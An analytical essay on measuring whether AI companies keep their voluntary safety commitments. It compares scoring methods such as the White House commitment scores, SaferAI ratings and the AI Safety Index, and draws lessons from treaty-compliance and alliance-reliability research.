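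Yes-or-no scores for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can hide weak compliance and conflicting evidence. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers for the AI Lab Watch project, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the White House commitments, though often weakly. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded flaws in its models, contrary to the commitment. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the programme covered model issues. Unless the rules changed in between, one of these accounts is wrong, but OpenAI's score of 83.3% does not reflect that doubt.

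### Points for promises that did not apply

A company could also earn points on commitments that did not apply to it. The fifth White House commitment concerns marking AI-generated audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave all four of its points by default to companies whose models produce neither. The average score for this commitment was 92.2%, the highest of the eight commitments. Among the eight companies that make audio or image models, the average was 83.9%, which would still be the highest.

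Points given by default make more difference to individual companies' scores. Anthropic got four of its 24 points by default for marking generated audio and images, because its models generate neither. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 80% to 77% (20 points out of 26). Palantir, a data-analysis company, got seven of its 14 points by default: the same four, plus three for protecting model weights, because as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models. On the indicators that did apply, its score falls from 47% to 30% (7 points out of 23).

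Palantir's score also accounts for the paper's two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned a total of eight, or 17%. Adding Palantir's three default points brings the total to 11, or 22.9%. The paper's text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for security and reports that no company got full marks, but the score sheet shows Palantir with all three. The 17% figure is better to quote because it counts only measures that companies had described.

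Leaving Palantir out of both the points earned and the points available would be better still, and gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. The choice hardly affects the average here, but if a record consisted of pledges to pause that no model had yet triggered, counting each pledge as kept by default would produce a compliance rate of 100%.

### Promises, practices and violations

A compliance score doesn't measure how demanding the promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They rated twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers published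 the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall concerns things that at least one competitor has already promised to do. The difference is largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

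These figures rate the content of the frameworks, not compliance, so Cohere's 8% and Anthropic's 34% would be the same whether or not the companies followed their frameworks. The figures still help in judging a compliance record. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and nobody outside a company can establish that it failed to consider something. Many also describe risk limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable meaning. If a framework consists mostly of promises like these, a clean record is weak evidence about the company.

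The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

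Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Some indicators concern conduct or its results, such as how a company responded to serious incidents and how its models did on safety tests. Others concern the quality of its plans, the content of its framework, or how much it publishes. A company can also gain credit for signing the EU Code of Practice, which is making a promise, and for answering the institute's own survey. The four companies that did not answer the survey had the four lowest overall scores. The survey gave the other five an extra chance to present evidence, but this pattern doesn't show that not answering caused the low scores, since a company with little to report has little reason to reply.

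A company can get a bad grade in the index without having broken a promise. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai all lack a full safety framework, and the institute urges each of them to publish one. Of the four, only Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the sixteen companies that promised one at Seoul. That difference may not matter to a buyer who wants to know how safely a company works, but it should matter to someone trying to predict whether a company will keep its next promise.

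The institute does not assess how companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough. Wang and colleagues did assess it, and mostly gave zeros. The institute's approach avoids marking companies down for not disclosing, but it leaves an important practice out of the grade. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the reviewers agreed, which they can do for the White House scores. The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work. The institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. If both sources rank a company's framework highly, that is weaker confirmation than it looks.

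The Midas Project's log, Watchtower, comes closest to measuring conduct. It records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes one entry about Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had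 already been running on this new model.

If she is right, users had a week's access to a model whose evaluations Google had not published. A score like Wang and colleagues' would probably miss this, because it covers one flagship model per company on one date. The log, however, depends heavily on how its compilers read each promise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in the dispute over the model it rated "High" for cybersecurity, said it had tried to clarify its framework's meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI thus explained its promise in the same document that described how it had carried the promise out. A careful log would record the promise, the conduct and the company's answer separately, so readers who interpret the wording differently could still use the entry.

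Researchers who study governments also have to score promises that are only partly kept. The G7 and G20 Research Groups, based at the University of Toronto, check whether countries carry out selected commitments from each summit. A country gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. On a similar scale, scorers could count Salesforce's 19 red-teaming exercises as partial compliance.

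People often convert the average score to a percentage by treating −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%, so an average of +0.5 becomes 75%. A country that fully kept half of its commitments and partly kept the rest would get 75%, and so would one that fully kept three quarters and failed on the rest. The second country is a riskier partner for anyone who depends on one particular promise. The average also depends on which commitments are scored, since including more easy ones raises it. A three-point scale for AI companies would still need a fourth mark for "unknown".

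| Method | Promises | Disclosure | Quality | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Takes them as given | Main subject | Minimum standard only | Only as companies describe it |
| Stelling and colleagues | Main subject | Published frameworks only | Detail and coverage of the promises | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Partly | Partly | Main subject, by expert judgement | Partly, through incidents and model tests |
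| Midas Project's log | Quotes the relevant wording | Partly, when a company promised to publish | No | Main subject, but only apparent failures and policy changes |
| G7 and G20 Research Groups | Selected summit commitments | No | Distinguishes full from partial compliance | Main subject |

### The denominator problem

A compliance rate is the number of promises kept divided by the number that fell due. A log of violations provides neither number. Suppose a log lists four breaches by one company and two by another. If 40 of the first company's promises had fallen due and four of the second's, the first broke 10% of its promises and the second 50%, even though the log shows twice as many breaches by the first.

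Attention also affects the count of breaches. Watchdogs have more chances to find a breach at a company that releases a model every month than at one that releases a model every year, and journalists look harder at famous companies.

Some lists also include items that are not broken commitments. *Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the advocacy group ControlAI, collects broken promises, inconsistent statements and what the group calls "shifting baseline tactics". One entry cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years, and contrasts it with lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California. A critic may fairly call that inconsistent, but the entry does not belong in a compliance rate because the warning was not a promise.

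The Midas Project has also used a method that has a denominator. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker rates each organisation, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The accompanying report also found strengths, which a log of violations would not record. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed serious risks such as biological weapons in their policies.

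A weakness of scores that include every promise is that easy promises count as much as hard ones. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. All 16 also got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. At least 14 companies passed each of seven indicators. Without those seven, the average score falls from 53.3% to 41%.

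Removing the easiest questions always lowers an average, and neither 53.3% nor 41% is the true compliance rate. It is more useful to compare companies. Fourteen of the 16 got all seven easy points, so these points raised their scores without distinguishing between them. Keeping easy promises like these should barely change a forecast of future compliance.

A log of promises shows a clean record for a company that promised nothing. One way to fix this is to start from a list of safety practices and record, for each company, whether it promised each practice and whether it carried it out. A company that promised nothing would then have visible gaps in its row. Researchers would also label each promise as kept, partly kept, broken, withdrawn, not yet due, not applicable or unknown, and use a separate column to record how much the company gave up to keep it.

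Under this relabelling, eight of the 48 model-weight judgements become "kept, according to the company", Palantir's three become "not applicable", and the other 37 become "unknown". None becomes "broken". If the eight claims are true, companies could have put in place anywhere from 18% (only those eight) to 100% of the 45 applicable security measures. No scoring method can narrow that range without inspections or leaks.

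## What partial implementation shows

Wang and colleagues' scores on each indicator show which parts of the White House commitments each company carried out. This pattern matters more than the total score for predicting future compliance, because a company that publishes only flattering information could get the same total as one that carries out the difficult parts but documents them poorly.

### The parts that companies carried out

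All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but 11 described no measure that earned credit for protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.

The public reporting commitment shows the pattern most clearly. The score sheet gives these totals:

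| What the company reported | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

A company already writing a report on a new model can add its test results with little extra work, but the results may embarrass it. Amazon's report on its Nova models mentioned red-teaming by people and by automated tools but left out the findings. Some companies may have had nothing to report, since only seven earned the point for testing their models internally. Even so, the number of companies disclosing each kind of information falls steadily as the information becomes less useful for marketing and more useful to critics.

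Every company belonged to an information-sharing forum, but only nine shared non-public information with other companies, and only seven belonged to a forum that clearly dealt with risks.

### Cost, secrecy or poor fit

When a company appears to have kept only part of a commitment, it may have skipped the rest because it would have cost too much. It may also have done the work without saying so publicly, or the rest may have made little sense for its business. Only the first explanation is much help in predicting whether the company would keep a costly promise in future.

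There are three plausible explanations for the apparent partial implementation of the commitment to protect model weights. Companies may say little about their protections for security reasons. Strict controls can also slow down the researchers who use the weights every day. Finally, the commitment may have been less relevant to some signatories, since some barely developed models and Meta gave away the weights of its main models, although the commitment also covered weights it had not yet released.

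Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose businesses depend on advanced models, described at least one security measure. Meta did not, and neither did any of the ten companies outside the forum. This is a rough test, but a poor fit between the commitment and the company's business probably explains many of the zeros, though not all, because Cohere and Inflection also trained their own models.

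An inspector could test whether secrecy explains a score of zero by asking to see the security measures in confidence. A company that had done the work could show it and would then pass. Cost is harder to establish from outside, though budgets, staff testimony and timing would help. If a company introduced a measure soon after a big customer demanded it or a rival had to introduce it too, cost probably explains the earlier gap.

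Eight companies got no points for the two indicators on bounties. Undisclosed programmes are a poor explanation for this, because outsiders will not report flaws to a programme they have never heard of. Salesforce ran a bounty programme, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because the company did not specify whether the programme covered its AI systems, which it could do in one sentence.

The gap in sharing information with government may also reflect which companies the government approached. A government testing body with limited staff had good reason to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, and may never have approached Adobe. A forecaster would want to know which companies had refused an agreement, but the scores do not record this.

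### Whether high compliance means easy promises

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about what high compliance means. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, because calculating a compliance rate would require deciding how much weight to give Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the cynical view, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is equally impossible to prove, so they choose the assumption they find more useful for improving compliance.

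They give several reasons to find it plausible. Governments cannot constantly reassess whether every treaty is still worth following, so officials follow the existing rule unless something important changes. An official who proposes breaking the rule outright has to work hard to persuade others. States also help to write the treaties they sign, and need not sign ones that go against their interests.

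Chayes and Chayes attribute most lapses to ambiguous wording, governments that lack the money or expertise to comply, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control, rather than to deliberate violation. They favor clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and see little need for punishment. They also say that compliance with a treaty does not have to be perfect, only acceptable given the interests the treaty protects.

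Ambiguity explains some of the gaps in the White House scores. Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation, because Apple, Meta and Nvidia are among the companies that received no credit for protecting model weights.

In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who supported deep cuts to music programmes. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

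States also choose their treaties, so Downs and colleagues want to know how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe depth directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend before then.

In their model, two states charge each other tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each state can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs for a time. When states value each period at 95% of the one before, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If states know this and are reluctant to punish one another,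 they will sign treaties that require only small cuts, and they will comply with them.

Several agreements look shallow by this measure. The first US–Soviet agreement limiting strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where agreements became more demanding, as in world trade, enforcement also became stronger. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some later arms treaties made large cuts with little enforcement. But they question how deep these treaties were, because the Soviet system that provides the comparison no longer existed.

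They also dispute that most violations are innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, Japan built a battleship 95% heavier than it had announced, a difference too large to result from an ambiguous clause.

Both schools can cite oil tanker rules as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. An inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports the case for openness. But ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Inspection and penalties changed together, so the case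 doesn't show how much each contributed. A promise to red-team is more like the old discharge limits, because breaches are hard to see.

Measuring the depth of the White House commitments requires knowing what each company was doing before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they have changed anything. Such changes can be hard to establish. For example, four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first White House commitments. They may have been planning it anyway, or they may have done it because they were about to promise to share information.

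### Whether signing changes conduct

The International Monetary Fund provides an unusually good test of whether a promise itself affects behavior. Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest on debt. Members choose whether and when to accept, and cannot formally withdraw their acceptance.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that governments accept Article VIII to convince investors that they will keep their markets open, and then comply to protect their reputation. Using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, she estimates that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to impose restrictions, after allowing for economic and political differences.

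Simmons also examined which signatories broke the promise. A country in a region where restrictions were widespread (one standard deviation above the average) was 62 percentage points more likely to impose them than one in a region where they were rare (one standard deviation below). A similar increase in respect for the rule of law lowered the probability by 45 points. Governments with better bureaucracies imposed more restrictions, which does not fit the theory that states break promises because they lack capacity, though she notes that capacity matters less when a treaty only requires a government to refrain from something.

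In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to question whether signing had caused the difference. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, but much of this gap appeared before countries signed. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before acceptance. The IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before making the promise.

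Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, so a researcher cannot separate the drug's effect from the effect of people's reasons for taking it. Some of a government's reasons for signing, such as a real commitment to open markets, are also hard to measure. She therefore used a selection model, which estimates the decision to sign and the later conduct together, to account for unrecorded influences. This reduced the estimated effect of signing to about 13 percentage points, and she concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain governments.

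Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that governments do not sign at random. If they did, signing would do little to reassure investors. But a treaty can discourage governments that do not intend to comply from signing, and still restrain those that have signed when they are later tempted to break it. Governments may also have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the fall in restrictions before signing.

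Their statistical objection is more damaging. They ran von Stein's model without its correction for unmeasured influences, and the estimated effect for countries a year past their last restriction was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 with the correction. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the drop from 27 to 12.9. Most of the drop came from other modeling choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. They also found that one variable in her model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

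Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They started with 66 countries that they could follow from four years before signing to one year after. They looked for close matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign, based on past restrictions, income, trade and other characteristics. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and 24.2 points in the next. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 3.9 to 43.1.

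The interval is wide, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Matching also left out about a third of the signatories. In the matched group, the share with restrictions hardly fell before signing (from 70.5% to 65.9% in one version of the data), so the countries left out may have been those that reformed most beforehand. The IMF also preferred to admit countries only after they had lifted their restrictions, which could explain some of the fall at signing. The promise probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain, and the countries that signed already differed from those that did not.

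The same uncertainty affects any forecast about a company. If it kept its earlier promises because they suited its business, it will probably keep similar ones while they still suit it. If a promise made it continue something it would otherwise have stopped, that is much better evidence of what it will do when the next promise becomes inconvenient. If Wang and colleagues are right about why the early White House signatories scored well, those scores mainly show that the commitments suited those companies.

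### Policies that leave practice unchanged

A company can also adopt a policy and carry on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations create departments, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them. When the procedures would interfere with daily work, an organisation may keep them separate from that work and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. People inside and outside the organisation may assume in good faith that the work follows the policy, so decoupling need not involve a deliberate lie.

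Decoupling is harder to detect than selective implementation. If a company carries out six parts of a commitment and ignores two, an outsider may notice the missing two. A company that decouples still has a policy, a committee or a team to point to. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of action at a company that has changed nothing. Scores based on company documents will often miss this, because the company can produce the documents without changing what it does.

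One of the indicators covered more than formal arrangements. To get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had built safety assessments into their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Adobe had described its AI ethics engineering team and some of the team's work, but got no credit because there was no clear evidence of the team's power.

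Proving decoupling would take evidence about daily practice, so a zero on this indicator is not enough. Former employees could say whether the company follows its published process, and records could show how often managers overruled the safety team. If reviewers have approved every model for three years, the models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may have no power to stop one. If the company had delayed even one launch at the reviewers' request, that would be better evidence of their power than any number of approvals.

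### Weighting promises by cost

Suppose companies A and B have each made ten promises, two hard to keep and eight easy, and each has kept eight. Company A broke both hard ones, and Company B broke two easy ones. Each now makes another promise that is hard to keep.

| Method | Forecast for A | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Count all ten promises equally, starting from Beta(6,4) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Count only the costly promises, starting from Beta(6,4) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
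| Use the two-type calculation for all ten | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The last row uses the invented probabilities for reliable and unreliable companies from the earlier two-type example. Starting from even odds, the odds that each company is reliable become

A: (0.98/0.95)⁸ × (0.10/0.70)² = 0.026

B: (0.98/0.95)⁶ × (0.02/0.05)² × (0.90/0.30)² = 1.74.

Company A therefore has a 2.6% chance of being reliable, and Company B has a 63% chance. A forecaster who ignored cost would give A a 70% chance of keeping its new promise, but one who considered cost would expect A to break it.

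A simple count of kept promises can also rank the two companies in the opposite order from the forecast. If B had broken a third easy promise, it would have kept seven promises to A's eight, but its forecast chance of keeping the new hard promise would still be 0.54, well above A's 0.32. Someone who only needed a company to keep an easy promise, such as publishing a monthly report, might reasonably prefer A, which has never broken one.

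These figures treat A's two costly breaches as separate evidence. If both came from one decision to rush a launch, they should count for less. Treating them as a single breach would raise A's forecast to 0.39.

Deciding which promises are costly is difficult. An analyst who decides after seeing which promises companies broke will be tempted to call those the costly ones, which makes the argument circular. Judging cost by the share of companies that kept each promise has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues gave none of the 16 White House signatories the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though an educational programme that met their standard would cost far less than a delayed launch. Anthropic had consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles an AI system should follow, but they gave it no credit because the project did not improve public understanding.

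It is better to estimate, before a promise falls due, how much revenue, staff time, computing power or lead over competitors the company would give up by keeping it. The estimate has to be specific to the company, because a three-month pause might matter very little to a developer with a year's lead, while one whose closest rival is a month behind could lose its lead.

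## Whether states that break agreements break the next ones

Keeping a military alliance may mean going to war, so it is about as demanding a commitment as a government can make, and no court enforces it. Political scientists have data on which alliances governments honoured in wars as far back as 1816.

Most of this research explains why states break alliances or how other states respond. Very little of it tests whether a state that broke one alliance was more likely to break the next.

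### How often states honour alliances

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances depend heavily on how researchers read the treaties. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes two early studies that counted alliances as honoured in only 27% and 23% of cases. In 2000 Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many alliances promise only neutrality or consultation, and that others apply only to certain enemies or regions. They counted only cases in which the treaty's terms applied, compared each state's conduct with what it had promised, and found that states kept their word 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

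Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured 50% of their commitments. For defence pacts, in which states promise to fight for an ally under attack, the rate was 41%. That rate fell from 61% before 1945 (36 of 59 commitments) to 14% from then on (6 of 43), based on figures that Storm reports.

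Storm doubts that alliances became so unreliable. By this count, the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945, although most of its alliances survived. An ally honours its commitment only if it joins the war by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. Providing weapons, bases or warships does not count, even if it ends the crisis. Most American treaties with a single ally require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves open whether it must fight. Two of the five American cases come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

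The alliances that wars test are also probably less reliable than average, because an aggressor has reason to avoid a country whose allies look reliable. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO counts as untested because the data cover only wars between states, and the attackers of September 2001 were not a state.

More recently, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimated that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two hundred years. It also found lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with several members, but attributed this to a small number of closely related cases. A few connected wars can shift the rate for a whole era, much as a single unpublished report can lower a company's score on many indicators.

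A forecaster could therefore defend any base rate from about 50% to 75% for promises of this kind. The choice of base rate affects the forecast as much as a good deal of evidence about a particular state would.

### Why states break them

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, asked why states failed to honour about a quarter of their alliances, when the burden of forming one should lead governments to sign only those they expect to keep. She expected failures where breaking a promise would do a state little harm, or where something important had changed since it signed. Her data for 1816 to 1944 supported both ideas. Non-democracies and major powers, which she argues suffer less for going back on their word, were more likely to violate their alliances. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy were also strong predictors of violation.

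Long reanalysed her 143 cases in *A Winning Proposition?*. Each case covers one state at a moment when an alliance required it to act. A change in the state's power, defined as a shift of more than 10% in its score on a standard index of national capabilities, had the largest effect on the probability of violation. A political change, defined as a move of at least two points on a scale of democracy, had the next largest. Democracy had a smaller effect, and major-power status no longer had a clear effect.

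Long's model also included a past record, but it was the war record of the ally asking for help. States more often honoured alliances with countries that had won many earlier wars. Long thinks they expected such an ally to win again, which would make the promise easier to keep.

*Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) reports the results of a 2007 study by Leeds and Savun of two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. The risk that a member would break the alliance for its own advantage rose by 152% after a change in a member's military power, by 128% when a member found a new outside ally, and by 77% when a member's political institutions changed. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied changes of leader between 1919 and 2001. They found that a breach was nearly four times as likely in non-democracies after a leader with a different base of support took over.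 They found no such effect in democracies.

Researchers still disagree about whether democracies are more reliable in general. Gartzke and Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene for their allies. Nieman and Gibler argue on the blog *Political Violence at a Glance* that democracies look more reliable only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where wars seldom test their promises. A clean record that resulted from being in a peaceful region would be weak evidence of how a state would behave in a dangerous one.

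For companies, the closest equivalents to these changes are probably a new controlling owner, a new chief executive or the loss of a technical lead. An analyst can observe all three before a promise falls due.

### Whether violators violated again

None of the five variables in Leeds's model is the state's own history of keeping or breaking alliances. The closest thing to a direct test is a list that LeVeck and Narang compiled for another purpose. Its 58 entries give the years in which 38 states violated alliances between 1919 and 1989.

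Even if violations were random, some states would have several. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, count 149 states that belonged to alliances between 1919 and 2001. If each of those states had been equally likely to commit each of the 58 violations, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare, independent events, would give the expected number of repeat violators.

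| Violations by one state | States on the list | States expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 48 |
| At least 2 | 7 | 8.7 |
| At least 3 | 6 | 1.1 |
| At least 4 | 5 | 0.1 |

Seven states committed a second violation, about as many as chance would produce. But six of those seven committed a third, and five of those six committed a fourth, so violations were concentrated in a few states far more than chance can explain.

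That does not prove those states were less trustworthy. The seven were Germany, France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Egypt, Iraq and Jordan, and some had many more promises to break than most countries. In 1967 the Soviet Union had 12 two-member alliances, the most of any state in the period, whereas states in alliances averaged 0.62 a year. A state with twenty times as many alliances could commit more violations while keeping a larger share of its promises.

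The Second World War also accounts for much of the concentration. Of the 20 repeat violations, Germany, France, Italy and the Soviet Union committed 12 between 1938 and 1945. First violations cluster too. Six date from 1949, when the Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe broke with Yugoslavia, so one dispute gave six countries a record of violating agreements.

The list also understates repetition in one respect, because the data end in 1989. Sixteen states committed their first violation in 1970 or later, which left few years for a second, and none committed one. Of the 22 states that started earlier, seven (32%) violated again.

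The violations in Narang and LeVeck's data include cases in which a state simply declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations. Some of these would be withdrawals rather than breaches if the treaty allowed the state to leave.

A proper test would record, for every occasion on which an alliance required a state to act, how often that state had kept and broken its earlier alliances. It would then compare how often states with different records complied under similar conditions. Researchers could start by adding these histories to Leeds's 143 cases, although few states appear there often enough to have much of a history.

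### How allies treat a state with a poor record

There is far more research on how other governments react to a violation. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances because earlier research on crises had found little evidence that reputation matters. An alliance is a public promise, so other governments can compare what a state said with what it did. Gibler tracked the records of individual leaders and found that those who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, tracked the records of states instead, using data from 1816 to 2000 and giving old violations less weight than recent ones. They found that states with a reputation for upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to join future alliances.

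Kimball and Alatassi made a simple comparison of 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 (94%) formed another after 1949, compared with 31 (74%) of the 42 that had not. Kimball and Alatassi conclude that violating an alliance is no obstacle to future cooperation.

This test is crude because powerful, active states both make and break more alliances, and because a single new alliance in more than half a century was enough to count. The comparison shows that other states rarely shun a violator completely, but not whether violators had to accept worse terms or wait longer.

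LeVeck and Narang asked whether the circumstances of a violation matter. The number of a state's past violations was only weakly associated with its chance of gaining a new alliance in a given year, and the association disappeared once they controlled for the time since its last new alliance. They then gave violations more weight if few other states were committing them at the time. By that measure, states with worse records were less likely to gain a new alliance, based on 4,794 yearly observations of states.

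Mali's violation in 1960 scores 6 points on their scale, and Malta's in 1987 scores 81. Each point lowers the log odds of a new alliance by an estimated 0.01 or so, which means the 75-point gap would cut the odds roughly in half. Because the published estimate is rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

On this scale, Malta's single violation gives it a higher score than the Soviet Union had after five (59), because so few states were defaulting in 1987. It is reasonable to forgive a state that defaulted when many others were too, but it is much less clear that one violation in calm times should count for more than five in bad times, especially if the next promise will also fall due in bad times.

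The penalty seems to fade. After a violation, a state's chance of gaining an alliance first falls and then rises for about 15 years.

Governments that accept an unreliable ally take precautions. Narang and LeVeck compare alliances to investments, which people diversify so that one failure will not ruin them. In 602 cases where a state gained an alliance, each past violation made it about 4% more likely that the alliance would have three or more members instead of two. In a larger alliance, an attacked state depends less on any one member. Unreliable members also tended to be militarily stronger, which suggests that their partners were accepting more risk in return for more help. The effect is modest, since including past violations raised the share of variation explained by one percentage point, in a model that explained about 30%.

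*Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (Mattes 2012) examined the text of two-member alliances from 1919 to 2001. When a prospective member had violated past agreements, the parties were more likely to specify exactly when their obligations applied, tie the alliance to other issues or set up joint institutions. They did so mainly when they were about equally powerful. A major power may not need such protections, and a weak state cannot insist on them even if it wants them.

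These studies of partners' behaviour are evidence about reputation. They show that governments act as though a state's record predicts its future behaviour, but the governments could be wrong. A government might also avoid a violator to punish it, without expecting it to offend again. Leeds and Long study violations but leave out the violator's earlier record. None of this alliance research therefore tests whether a violation predicts another by the same state.

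### Whether observers look at the record

Some scholars doubt that governments give much attention to past conduct. Their evidence comes mostly from crises in which one state threatens another and each must guess whether the other will back down. They study reputations for resolve, meaning the willingness to carry out threats, so their findings apply only indirectly to promises.

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) applies a psychological theory to three European crises before the First World War. According to the theory, people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances. When a state backs down, its opponent is pleased, attributes the retreat to circumstances, and so does not expect another. The state's allies are dismayed and may decide that it is weak. On this view, two governments can disagree about whether the same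 act counts as part of a state's record.

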